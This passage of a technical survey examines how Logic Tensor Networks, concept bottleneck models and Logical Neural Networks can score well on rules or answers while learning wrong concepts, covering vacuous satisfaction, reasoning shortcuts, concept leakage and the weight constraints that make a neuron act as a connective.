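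A flawless network can also score low on "there exists", as in the earlier example of a pedestrian in one of ten image regions. In the digit-addition task, the label 3 gives the formula "there are two digits that add up to 3, and the images show them". Four pairs of digits fit, from (0, 3) to (3, 0). A network that recognises both images with certainty gives one pair the value 1 and the others 0, so the formula scores 0.25 with p = 1 and 0.79 with p = 6. For the label 9, which has ten possible pairs, the scores are 0.1 and 0.68. Satisfaction can therefore increase as p rises during training, even if the network does not improve.

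Vacuous satisfaction also raises the scores of rules with an IF part. Suppose ten of 1,000 street images contain a pedestrian, and a network recognises all ten but never outputs "stop". The rule "if a pedestrian is on the crossing, stop" holds vacuously for the other 990 images, so it scores 0.99 with p = 1 and 0.90 with p = 2.

LTN's guarded quantifiers can remove these cases. A guard selects the objects that meet a condition before the aggregator runs, so "for all images with a pedestrian, stop" scores 0 here. No gradient passes through the guard, so training on the rule cannot directly weaken the condition. But if the guard relies on the network's own pedestrian output and the network detects none, the selection is empty and LTN gives "for all" the value 1. The guard has to use reliable outside information, such as human labels, to reveal that a network misses pedestrians.

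In the 2016 experiment, "smoking causes cancer" reached a satisfaction of 77%, although two of the four recorded smokers in the first group, f and g, did not have cancer. The score is a harmonic mean, which is 0 if any of its inputs is 0, so the rule could reach 77% only because the network's outputs no longer fully matched the recorded facts about f and g. The score is easy to misread because it measures the rule against those outputs, and training can raise it by changing them instead of finding a rule that fits the facts.

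### Asking a trained network about a formula

To query an LTN system, a developer writes a formula and computes its value from the trained networks' outputs. The formula need not have been used in training. The developer can also look up the vector assigned to a name, or evaluate a formula on new objects. Evaluating a formula on new objects is the most useful query for checking a rule label, because satisfaction during training is measured only on the training data.

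The 2020 paper tests querying on a network that predicts the colour and sex of crabs from their measurements. Its training rules included "no crab is both blue and orange". During training, the experimenters queried three formulas outside the knowledge base. The truth value of "every blue crab is not orange" moved towards true, while those of "every blue crab is orange" and "every blue crab is male" moved towards false, as they should.

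The first of these is a weaker test than it appears, because the query is almost identical to the rule used in training. If b and o are the truth values of "blue" and "orange", the training rule has the value 1 − b·o for each crab. The query has the value 1 − b + b·(1 − o), which is also 1 − b·o. The two differ only in the tiny ε and the value of p.

Training used p = 2 and queries used p = 5, because exceptions can disrupt training but should count heavily when checking a rule. The choice of p changes the score of a false statement. If half the crabs are blue and the network classifies every crab correctly and with certainty, "every blue crab is orange" scores 0.13 with p = 5, 0.29 with p = 2 and 0.5 with p = 1.

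A second test used the same 14 people. "Everyone with cancer smokes" came close to true, and "if either of two people has cancer, they are friends" came close to false. The first statement does not follow from the rules, since a non-smoker with cancer would break none of them. It describes a pattern this network learned for these 14 people, so it is useful for understanding how the network behaves but unreliable as a guide to what the rules imply.

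The paper shows this danger with a knowledge base containing only "A or B". A does not follow from it, because B alone could be true. When the truth values a and b both start at 0, training raises them together, since the derivatives of "A or B" with respect to a and b are 1 − b and 1 − a. All ten runs ended with A and B both true, so querying them would have wrongly confirmed that A follows. Other starting points would have shown that A need not be true. For example, simple gradient ascent from a = 0.1 and b = 0.6 ends with b at 1 and a at about 0.19.

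The proposed remedy is to search for a counterexample by minimising the value of A, with a penalty whenever the knowledge base's satisfaction score falls below a cut-off (0.95 in the test). This search found the case in which A is false and B is true. If a search finds no counterexample, in LTN the statement is then assumed to follow, but this is not a proof, because gradient descent can miss a counterexample in a large network.

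### Later versions and the case of the missing violations

*logLTN* (Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger, 2023) does the whole calculation in logarithms. AND adds the logarithms of its inputs, "for all" averages them, and OR and "there exists" use a smooth approximation of the maximum. Averaging prevents a rule about many objects from outweighing a rule about few. In a clustering task, the older log-product version ignored the rule that every cluster must contain a point, because that rule had five instances while others ranged over 801 data points.

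An average of logarithms corresponds to a geometric mean of truth values, so the score depends on how confident the network is in its mistakes. If 90 instances have a truth value of 1 and ten have 0.01, the rule scores 0.63. If the ten have 0.0001 instead, it scores 0.40, although rounding each truth value to 0 or 1 gives the same result in both cases. An alternative OR that Badreddine and colleagues tested and rejected could produce a truth value of about 150.

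Their largest experiment gives the clearest evidence against judging a network by how well it obeys rules. The network had to identify 59 types of object in photographs and decide which objects were parts of others. It had labels for only 5% of the training data and 57 rules, such as "whatever a cap is part of is a bottle". The table shows averages over five runs.

| Version | Rule violations | Accuracy on object types |
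|---|---|---|
| Stable product, p = 2 | 1,196 | 1.9% |
| Stable product, p = 6 | 24,325 | 34.5% |
| Log-product | 16,313 | 53.4% |
| logLTN | 10,708 | 55.5% |

The version with by far the fewest violations was about as accurate as a network that gives every object the same label, which would be right 1 time in 59, or 1.7%. It put objects into types that few rules mention, such as "background", and predicted that nothing was part of anything else. Badreddine and colleagues explain that the aggregator treated the three formulas carrying the labels as outliers among 60. If the other 57 formulas were completely true and these three completely false, satisfaction at p = 2 would still be 0.78.

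This is vacuous satisfaction on a larger scale than in the missing-6 task, where LTN also satisfied a rule without learning the concept. The score can also be high when concepts do not match their names, which is the subject of *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025).

Other versions extend what the formulas can describe. In *Interval Logic Tensor Networks*, Badreddine, Apriceno and colleagues (2023) represent events as time intervals with blurred edges and test the system on synthetic tasks. These intervals are durations, unlike the 2016 intervals, which set bounds on truth values. *Temporal Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) builds on this system. In *sLTN*, Rinaldi and Serafini (2026) add positions in a sequence or graph, so that a rule can refer to consecutive video frames. None of these extensions changes the basic relation between a score and the cases it is computed from.

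### Claims of interpretability in recent applications

Rinaldi and Serafini list applications in image analysis, medicine, biology and recommendation systems. For recommendations, they write that logical knowledge improves performance and also provides a way to explain the results. They present this explanatory benefit as a property of the method and don't measure it. The rules are readable, but they are part of the training loss and are absent from the trained network. A rule faithfully explains a recommendation only if it shaped that recommendation, which a developer could begin to check by training a second network without the rule.

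De Santis, Park and Zanichelli (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*, predict how hospital cases, loan applications and similar processes will end. They call LTN's tendency to satisfy formulas in ways that lower accuracy a fundamental limitation. Their system therefore trains for five passes with 80% of the weight on labels and 20% on rules, then discards weak rules and continues with the rest. This raised a transformer's accuracy from 52.3% to 65.3% on one of their four datasets, and by about one percentage point on another.

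They say that their method preserves interpretability and makes training more interpretable, but their three research questions are about accuracy, the value of the two training stages, and performance on cases that follow the rules. None is about whether a person can use the rules to predict what the network will do.

They also use satisfaction to choose rules. Each rule gets the score m · e^(−λv), where m is its average satisfaction on a validation set, v is the variance of that satisfaction, and λ is 1 or 2. A rule whose condition never occurs in the validation set has an average of 1 and no variance, so it gets the highest possible score. A rule that applies to one case in ten and fails whenever it applies still scores 0.82 with λ = 1.

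The formula in the code can also differ from the rule in the documentation. One of their examples is "if a medical history review occurs, an examination must follow". The logical translation they print joins the two parts with AND, so it requires every case to include a review. A patient who never had a review satisfies the original rule, but a satisfaction score computed from the printed formula would count that patient as a violation.

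## Whether the learned concepts mean what their names say

A network can satisfy every rule, give the right answer on every training example, and still have concepts that do not match their names. Rules relate concepts to one another and to the answers, but they do not describe what a pedestrian or a handwritten 3 looks like. The network has to learn that from images, which often come with labels for the answers but not for the concepts. In MNIST Addition, a typical case, only the sums of the digits are labelled.

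*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that achieves the best possible score on the training answers but differs from the true concepts. More training on the same examples can't remove a shortcut, because the loss is already as low as it can go.

The simplest case is a network that predicts each concept with certainty. Let g be the true concepts behind an image, α(g) the concepts the network outputs, and β the rules, which turn concepts into an answer. The network has a shortcut if α(g) differs from g for some g, but β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data. The number of shortcuts in a task is the number of functions α that meet the second condition, minus one for the correct function. This number depends on the rules, which combinations of concepts occur in the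 data, any other terms in the loss, and which functions the network's architecture can represent.

### Three ways to read five digits

MNIST-Half is an addition task with handwritten digits from 0 to 4. The training data contain only four kinds of sum: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. One network reads each image separately, so it assigns a digit h(0) to images of 0, h(1) to images of 1, and so on.

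The first sum forces h(0) to be 0, and the next then forces h(1) to be 1. The other two require h(2) + h(3) = 5 and h(2) + h(4) = 6, which leaves two equations for three unknowns. If the network can only output digits from 0 to 4, exactly three assignments fit:

| | Images of 0 | Images of 1 | Images of 2 | Images of 3 | Images of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Shortcut A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
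| Shortcut B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

All three assignments give the right sum for every training pair, so more images of the same four sums would not distinguish them. They differ on new sums such as 3 + 4, where the intended assignment gives 7, shortcut A gives 5 and shortcut B gives 3. If the network can output all ten digits, six assignments fit instead of three, because h(2) can then be any digit from 0 to 5.

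The network misclassifies the digits but still outputs the correct sum. This differs from vacuous satisfaction because the network applies the addition rule to every pair.

### Why the choice of operators does not remove the ambiguity

All t-norms agree when their inputs are exactly 0 or 1. If a network reads every 2 as a 3 and every 3 as a 2 with full certainty, the formula for "the digits add up to 5" still has the value 1 under the Gödel, product and Łukasiewicz operators. Marconato and colleagues use this agreement to prove that Logic Tensor Networks has the same fully certain shortcuts as two probabilistic systems, DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss. The ambiguity comes from the rules and the data, which are the same in all three systems.

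Operators do affect the formula's value when the network is uncertain. Suppose a network gives each of the three assignments a weight of 1/3. For images of a 2 and a 3, it then gives 1/3 to each of the digits 2, 3 and 4 for the first image and 1/3 to each of 3, 2 and 1 for the second. Three pairs of these digits add up to 5, so the formula is an OR of three ANDs. Its value is 0.33 with Gödel operators, 0.30 with product operators and 0 with Łukasiewicz operators. If the network is certain of any one of the three assignments, the value is 1. All three families therefore reward the network for settling on an assignment, but the reward is the same whether or not that assignment is correct.

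Some uncertain shortcuts exist in one family and not in another. Take the rule "stop exactly when the light is red or a pedestrian is present", and a network that outputs 0.5 for both concepts whenever either is present. The Łukasiewicz OR of 0.5 and 0.5 is 1, so the rule is completely true and training stops. The product OR gives 0.75 and the Gödel OR gives 0.5, so training continues, and may well move towards one of the certain shortcuts, such as calling every pedestrian a red light. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* states more generally that all systems that follow the rules share the certain shortcuts, while the uncertain ones can depend on the logic.

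### Adding rules to MNIST-Half

Adding one more sum, 0 + 2 = 2, makes the task unambiguous, because h(2) must then be 2, which also fixes h(3) and h(4). Takemura and Inoue added this sum and then two others, 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4, and measured how accurately seven systems recognised the digits from 0 to 4. The table shows four of the systems, with NeurASP in two versions. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

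| System | Four original sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | With 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.4% | 23.2% | 27.1% |
| NeurASP, digit pairs listed | 41.1% | 97.4% | 91.7% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| NeurASP, rule of addition | 41.0% | 41.1% | 91.5% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
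| Matrix method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 80.1% | 81.8% | 99.5% |

Both shortcuts get 0 and 1 right and the other three digits wrong. Zeros and ones make up 41.2% of the MNIST test images of these five digits, almost exactly the score of NeurASP and the matrix method in the first column. A single run that found the intended assignment would have scored close to 100% and raised the average, so probably all ten runs ended in a shortcut.

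The 19.1% for Logic Tensor Networks is better evidence of failed training than of a shortcut, although Takemura and Inoue describe systems of this kind as unable to escape their initial shortcuts. Any assignment that satisfies the four sums would recognise the zeros and ones and score about 41%. Zeros and fours each make up 19.1% of the test images, so a network would get this score by labelling every image zero or every image four, which breaks most of the rules. DeepProbLog and DeepStochLog never scored above 1% in this test, which is also too low for any assignment that satisfies the sums.

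The two versions of NeurASP received the same information, one as a list of every valid pair of digits and the other as the rule of addition, stated once. With 0 + 2 in the data, only the intended assignment was still possible in both, but the first version scored 97.4% and the second 41.1%. So an unambiguous task lets a system learn the right concepts but does not ensure that it will.

### How often shortcuts occur

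Marconato and colleagues first tested whether training on every combination of inputs would prevent shortcuts. They used two tasks, adding two digits and finding the parity of three bits (whether the number of ones is odd). For each task and system, they trained networks until 30 answered almost perfectly. On parity, all 30 networks learned a shortcut with each of the three systems. On addition, 82.9% of networks learned one with Semantic Loss, 96.7% with DeepProbLog and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks.

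These networks process all the inputs together, so they could, for instance, output the left digit's value as the right digit's. When the experimenters applied the same network to each input separately, the share fell to 0% everywhere. For addition, this is because 3 + 3 = 6 can only be right if h(3) is 3, and the same holds for every other digit. But processing the inputs separately does not always help. With the parity of two bits instead of three, a network that labels every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets all the answers right.

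Real data rarely contain every combination. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the training pairs cover only 16 of the 100 combinations of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Logic Tensor Networks read each digit separately and reached an F1 score of 98.1 out of 100 on the sums but only 0.3 on the digits. Anyone who judged the system only by its sums would have missed that it recognised almost no digits.

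The same pattern appears with photographs. For each dashcam image in the BDD-OIA dataset, a system has to decide which of four actions, such as stopping or turning left, are safe. The rules link the actions to 21 concepts, including red lights and pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog here because it guarantees that its answers obey the rules. It scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. A network can label pedestrians as red lights and still be right about stopping, because both are reasons to stop.

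Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, collected tasks like these in a suite called rsbench. It also includes SDD-OIA, a set of computer-generated traffic scenes that allows a test with changed rules. In that test the vehicle is an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency. If its network confuses pedestrians with red lights, the new rule lets it drive at pedestrians. The results for Logic Tensor Networks, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

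| Task | F1, answers | F1, concepts | F1, answers under changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 0.66 | 0.05 | – |
| Kand-Logic (patterns of coloured shapes) | 0.77 | 0.35 | – |
| SDD-OIA | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |

Some of the poor concept scores must reflect ordinary difficulty in training rather than shortcuts, because a shortcut by definition fits the training answers perfectly, and 0.66 on MNIST-EvenOdd is far from perfect. The drop from 0.82 to 0.72 also reflects more than concept quality. A classifier built on CLIP, a large pretrained image model, used no rules and fell by about as much, from 0.90 to 0.81, and Bortolotti and colleagues rated the concepts they extracted from it at only 0.43.

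### Checking a task before training

Because shortcuts depend on the rules and the data, a developer can look for them before training a network. Countrss, a program by Bortolotti and colleagues, writes the conditions for a shortcut as a logical formula and counts its solutions. When the data contain all eight combinations of three bits, it finds 6 solutions for the rule "the answer is the AND of the bits" and 24 for their parity, including the intended solution for each. The 6 are the ways of reordering three bits. For parity, the network can also flip any two of the bits, which multiplies the number by four. With a single training example, the count for parity rises to 192. For AND, it rises to 48 if the example's answer is true and 336 if it is false, because seven of the eight combinations make an AND false.

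Swapping each pair of concepts and checking whether the rules still hold would be quicker, but it can miss shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example with three symbols that stand for 0, 1 and 2. The rules say that the second symbol is one more than the first and the third is one more than the second, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but the assignments (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) satisfy both rules, just as (0, 1, 2) does.

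A complete check for shortcuts can take a lot of computation. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. We can quickly test a proposed shortcut against the rules, but to show that there is none, we have to exclude every possible assignment. In the worst case, this is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution, which no known method does efficiently for all formulas. Counting the shortcuts is harder still (#P-complete), and finding the fewest extra facts from a given list that would remove them is NP-hard.

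These results describe the worst case, but small tasks are easy to search. Takemura and colleagues used a logic solver to search eight rsbench tasks for shortcuts, and each search took about half a second or less. They also counted the shortcuts that remain if the network must use each concept exactly once.

| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if each concept occurs once |
|---|---|---|---|
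| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| CLE4EVR (3D objects) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

For MNIST-Half, both shortcuts give two digits the same name or leave a digit unused, so requiring each digit to be used once removes them. The figures for the larger tasks are less informative because the search stopped at 10,000 and represented each task with two to eight invented examples. The full training data could exclude many of the shortcuts it found.

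Takemura and colleagues also tried to remove shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one output at a time. MNIST-Half needed one output fixed and MNIST-EvenOdd two, but BDD-OIA needed all 21. On SDD-OIA the procedure failed even after 100 rounds. They link this failure to the NP-hardness of the repair problem, but that explanation is doubtful. Each round should fix an output that was still open, so none would be left after 21 rounds, and the fault is more likely in the implementation.

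### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. In MNIST-Half, a label for the 2, the 3 or the 4 determines the whole assignment, while labels for 0 and 1 add nothing. Larger tasks may need far more labels. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* points out that a flexible network can fit the labels on every combination of concepts it has seen and still be wrong on the rest. Ruling this out completely could require labels for every combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Large pretrained models could supply labels more cheaply, but they make mistakes even on basic concepts.

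Concept labels can also lower a model's score on the answers. On BDD-OIA, they raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2. A developer who selects models by action score would therefore reject the one with the higher concept score.

Marconato and colleagues compared several additions to the training of Logic Tensor Networks on MNIST-EvenOdd. Besides concept labels, they tried a reconstruction penalty, which requires the network to keep enough information to redraw the image, and an entropy penalty, which pushes it to use all ten digits equally often.

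| Addition to training | F1, sums | F1, digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Concept labels | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| All three | 98.1 | 98.5 |

None of the three remedies was enough alone, and reconstruction and entropy each made the sums much less accurate. Entropy and concept labels together solved the problem for Logic Tensor Networks. The same pair brought DeepProbLog's digit score to 88.0 but Semantic Loss's to only 41.5, so a remedy that works for one system may not work for another. The entropy penalty also relies on the concepts being about equally common, which is reasonable for handwritten digits but wrong for pedestrians, who appear in only a few street images.

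Another remedy is to train one network on several tasks that share concepts, so that an assignment has to satisfy the rules of all the tasks. In a test with handwritten digits, Logic Tensor Networks scored 0.0 on the digits when trained only on sums, 78.1 when trained only on products, and 98.3 when trained on both. Each new task needs its own labelled answers, but these may be easier to collect than concept labels.

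Adding tasks rules out shortcuts only if they are the right tasks. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* considers training data with only two pairs, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If the network must also say which digit of a pair is larger, it can still read the first pair as 3 and 6 and the second as 4 and 1. The paper recommends asking for the product instead and states that only the intended assignment then fits, which is not quite right, because a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets the sum and the product right. Sum, product and comparison together determine all four digits. In MNIST-Half, sum and product are enough, since h(2), the network's reading of a 2, has to belong to both {2, 3} and {2, 4}.

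When developers can't remove a shortcut, they can try to detect which concepts it affects by training several networks to high accuracy on the answers and comparing their concepts. In MNIST-Half, networks that learned different assignments would agree about 0 and 1 and disagree about 2, 3 and 4. An average over the networks would then be confident only about 0 and 1, which are the only digits the data determine. A method called bears works in a similar way. It needs no concept labels, but it multiplies the computation needed for training, and it only flags unreliable concepts without correcting them. Agreement is also weak evidence that the concepts are right, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut. The method may be most useful for showing developers which concepts to label.

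### Leakage: when a truth value carries more than its name

A concept can also fail to match its name even when every classification is correct. Suppose a network's output "pedestrian" is 0.12 on an empty dry road and 0.37 on an empty wet road. On the threshold reading, both values correctly mean that there is no pedestrian. But the difference between them reveals whether the road is wet, and later parts of the system can use that information, a problem called leakage.

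Fuzzy operators can extract this hidden information. The formula "pedestrian or pedestrian or pedestrian or pedestrian" is logically equivalent to "pedestrian", but its fuzzy value need not be:

| Operators | Dry road (0.12) | Wet road (0.37) |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Product | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.48 | 1 |

With product and Łukasiewicz operators, the formula is true after rounding exactly when the road is wet. The formula is artificial, but a set of rules that mentions the same atom in many places, or a learned layer that gives the atom a large weight, can have a similar effect. Gödel operators avoid this problem because their formulas always match Boolean logic after rounding. The problem returns if a later component uses the unrounded value, because 0.37 then passes through unchanged.

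Researchers established the problem in concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. The second step is usually a learned layer instead of a fixed set of rules. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that the concept values encode information beyond the named concepts, and that the obvious countermeasures do not fully prevent this. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) found that the parts of the input that influenced each concept did not correspond to anything meaningful.

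Training creates leakage because the network can lower its total penalty by making a concept slightly less accurate. Developers often train both steps together, with one penalty for wrong concepts and another for wrong answers. In the road example, the usual cross-entropy penalty for the concept is 0.13 when its value is 0.12 and 0.46 when its value is 0.37, so signalling a wet road adds 0.33. If the answer depends on the road and the network has no other way to pass this on, omitting the signal leaves it with a coin-flip guess, which has a penalty of 0.69 on every image.

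Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) report in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training the second step on concept probabilities improves the answers, but the resulting leakage corrupts the concepts and makes interventions less reliable. A supervisor who sees 0.37 for "pedestrian" and corrects it to 0 means to confirm that the road is empty. In the example, the correction also makes the rest of the system respond as if the road were dry.

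We can measure leakage by comparing how much information the network's concept values carry about the answer with how much the true concepts carry. If half of the empty roads are wet and the answer is whether to slow down for a wet road, the true concept "no pedestrian" carries no information about the answer, while the values 0.12 and 0.37 carry one bit. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into two scores in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. One measures extra information about the answer, and the other measures extra information that a concept carries about other concepts. They report that the scores predict well how a model behaves when someone intervenes on its concepts. Both scores require true concept labels, so they are unavailable in many of the tasks where shortcuts are most likely.

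The simplest way to reduce leakage is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before the next step uses it. In the road example, both values become 0 and the hidden bit disappears. A binary concept can carry at most one bit, so if that bit has to track pedestrians, it can't also encode the road.

Rounding lowers accuracy in two ways. First, if the answer depends on the road and no concept describes it, the system loses that information. Havasi and colleagues attribute this to an incomplete concept list and add unnamed binary concepts to supply what is missing. The named concepts then carry less unrelated information, but part of the answer depends on concepts that a reader can't interpret. Second, rounding discards legitimate uncertainty. Suppose "red light" and "pedestrian" each have a probability of 0.45 and are independent. The chance that at least one is present is about 70%, so the car should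 stop, but rounding makes both false and the car doesn't stop.

The size of the loss depends on the task. It was small in Bizzaro and Daniele's rule-learning experiments, but those used tabular data and rounded the weights of rules, so they are only a rough guide to the loss for concepts learned from images.

Hard concepts do not prevent reasoning shortcuts. When Marconato and colleagues tested Logic Tensor Networks on MNIST-EvenOdd, the system chose the single most likely digit for each image before computing the sum. This left no fractional values that could leak information, yet the system still got the sums right while misreading the digits. A developer can detect harmful leakage by rounding the concepts and checking whether the answers get worse. Rounding changes nothing for a shortcut like this one, so the developer can detect it only by comparing the predicted digits with correct labels.

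## Logical Neural Networks: neurons constrained to act as connectives

In a Logical Neural Network (LNN), each connective is a neuron, so labeling a neuron as a connective is a claim about that one unit and its weights. Riegel and colleagues designed LNNs partly to address the older problem of neurons that start out as ANDs and stop being ANDs during training.

### How networks built from rules lose their gates

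Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, worked with networks that start from rules written by people. Each rule becomes a unit with suitable weights. Ordinary training on examples then adjusts all the weights, and a program extracts a new set of rules from the trained network.

Suppose a unit has a weight of 4 on each of two inputs and fires when the weighted sum exceeds 6. If each input is 0 or 1, the unit computes AND, because one true input gives a sum of 4 and two give 8. Ordinary training does not prevent the first weight from rising to 7, and the unit would then fire whenever the first input is true, regardless of the second.

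*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* points out that almost every rule-extraction method assumes that training does not significantly shift the meaning of units, which lets the program reuse the names from the original rules. Towell and Shavlik found that the extracted rules closely reproduced the network's accuracy. This is good evidence that the rules describe the network's answers, but weaker evidence that the intermediate units still match their names, since a network can classify well even when the meanings of those units have drifted. Riegel and colleagues note that neurons in such networks do not necessarily keep behaving like logic gates, and they restrict the weights to preserve that behaviour.

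### Two constraints that make a neuron an AND

An LNN conjunction with inputs x₁, …, xₙ computes f(β − Σ wᵢ(1 − xᵢ)). The weights wᵢ are never negative, β is a bias, and f clips the result to between 0 and 1. Each input lowers the output in proportion to its distance from full truth. If β and all the weights are 1, this is the Łukasiewicz AND. De Morgan's law then gives the OR.

A threshold α, above 1/2 and at most 1, determines which values count. Values of at least α are true, values of at most 1 − α are false, and anything in between is neither. An AND has to satisfy two constraints:

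- **All true:** if every input is at least α, the output is at least α. The hardest case is when every input is exactly α, which gives β − (1 − α)·Σwᵢ ≥ α.
- **One false:** if any input is at most 1 − α, the output is at most 1 − α. The hardest case is when that input is exactly 1 − α and all the others are 1, which gives β − α·wᵢ ≤ 1 − α for each input.

Checking the hardest cases is enough because raising an input never lowers the output.

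The constraints can conflict. With n equal weights w, the all-true constraint requires β to be at least α + n(1 − α)w, and the one-false constraint requires it to be at most 1 − α + αw. A suitable β exists only if 2α − 1 ≤ w·((n + 1)α − n). The left side is positive, so the bracket must be too, and α must therefore exceed n/(n + 1). Unequal weights do not relax this requirement, because the smallest weight sets the upper limit on β while the sum of the weights sets the lower one. Riegel and colleagues derive the same two constraints in their appendix. They state the bound n/(n + 1) only later, for a different activation function, but it applies here as well.

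For two inputs and α = 0.8, the smallest possible weight is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and β must then be exactly 1.4. Two inputs at 0.8 give 1.4 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.8, the lowest value that counts as true. Inputs of 1 and 0.2 give 1.4 − 1.2 = 0.2, the highest value that counts as false. The connective also depends on the bias, since raising β to 2.6 without changing the weights turns the neuron into an OR.

The next table shows how α affects a two-input AND. The last column gives the share of input pairs for which the constraints determine whether the output is true or false.

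| α | Smallest weight | β at that weight | Input pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 3.1 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | only exact 0s and 1s |

A lower α covers more input values but needs a steeper neuron. Longer conjunctions need a higher α, above 0.909 for ten inputs and above 0.990 for a hundred.

### What the label AND guarantees

If every atom in a formula is clearly true or clearly false, every neuron's output is too, and it matches Boolean logic. This also holds for nested formulas, because an output of at least 0.8 counts as true when the next neuron takes it as input. With the product, by contrast, 0.8 AND 0.8 gives 0.64, which is below that threshold.

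When inputs lie between 1 − α and α, a neuron's label predicts very little about its output. Two neurons with weights of 3, one with β = 2.6 and the other with β = 2, both satisfy the constraints for α = 0.8, so both are correctly labelled AND. But if both inputs are 0.7, the first neuron outputs 0.8 (true) and the second 0.2 (false). Rounding inputs and outputs at 1/2 does not make the label reliable either. The neuron with weights of 1.5 outputs 0.2 for two inputs of 0.6, which is too false, and 0.575 for inputs of 1 and 0.45, which is too true, whereas a t-norm can only make a conjunction too false.

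In *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks*, Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues (2021) see this open region as an advantage because the network can fit its connectives to the data there. It also means that a reader needs the weights, the bias and α to know what a neuron labelled "AND" computes.

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* takes the opposite approach and drives the weights to −1, 0 or 1. Once every neuron has such weights and qualifies as a connective, the formula computes exactly what the network does, and anyone who knows the Łukasiewicz operators can recompute a patient's classification by hand. The connectives give the exact values over the whole range. But the threshold reading still fails, as it does for any Łukasiewicz AND or OR.

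### Bounds and inference in both directions

An LNN neuron outputs two numbers, a lower and an upper bound on a truth value. This separates two cases that a single 0.5 confuses. A half-true statement has both bounds at 0.5, while a statement about which the network has no information has bounds of 0 and 1. With α = 0.8, the four main states are:

| State | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
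| True | at least 0.8 | at least 0.8 |
| False | at most 0.2 | at most 0.2 |
| Unknown | at most 0.2 | at least 0.8 |
| Contradictory | above the upper bound | below the lower bound |

Inference uses an upward pass, which computes the bounds of a formula from those of its parts, and a downward pass, which tightens the bounds of one part using those of the formula and the other parts. Suppose the rule "if a pedestrian is on the crossing, stop" is fully true and "pedestrian" has a lower bound of 0.9. With unweighted Łukasiewicz neurons, the downward pass raises the lower bound of "stop" to 0.9. If another part of the system has already set the upper bound of "stop" to 0.2, the two bounds contradict each other. A developer can then see where the conflict is, whereas a fuzzy loss would only have produced a lower score.

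Bounds can only tighten, so the process always converges for formulas without quantifiers, but the bounds can remain wider than necessary. If nothing is known about A, both A and NOT A have bounds of 0 and 1, and so does "A or NOT A", although its Łukasiewicz value is always 1. Fagin and colleagues' decision procedure uses linear programming and can answer such questions exactly for Łukasiewicz and Gödel logic.

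The downward pass can also go wrong in a neuron whose upward behaviour is correct. Riegel and colleagues describe a conjunction whose value is 0, with one true input and one unknown input. Logically, the unknown input must be false. But if the activation function reaches 0 only when all inputs are 0, inverting it forces both inputs to 0, which contradicts the true input. They fix this by also computing the bound logically and keeping the looser of the two results.

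### Restoring the gradient

The clipping function f is flat wherever its argument is below 0 or above 1. For the AND with weights of 1.5, this leaves 60% of input pairs without a gradient, compared with 50% for the ordinary Łukasiewicz AND. A weight also gets no gradient when its input is fully true, because the derivative of the unclipped output with respect to that weight is xᵢ − 1. If all inputs are fully true but the conjunction should be false, training can therefore adjust only the bias.

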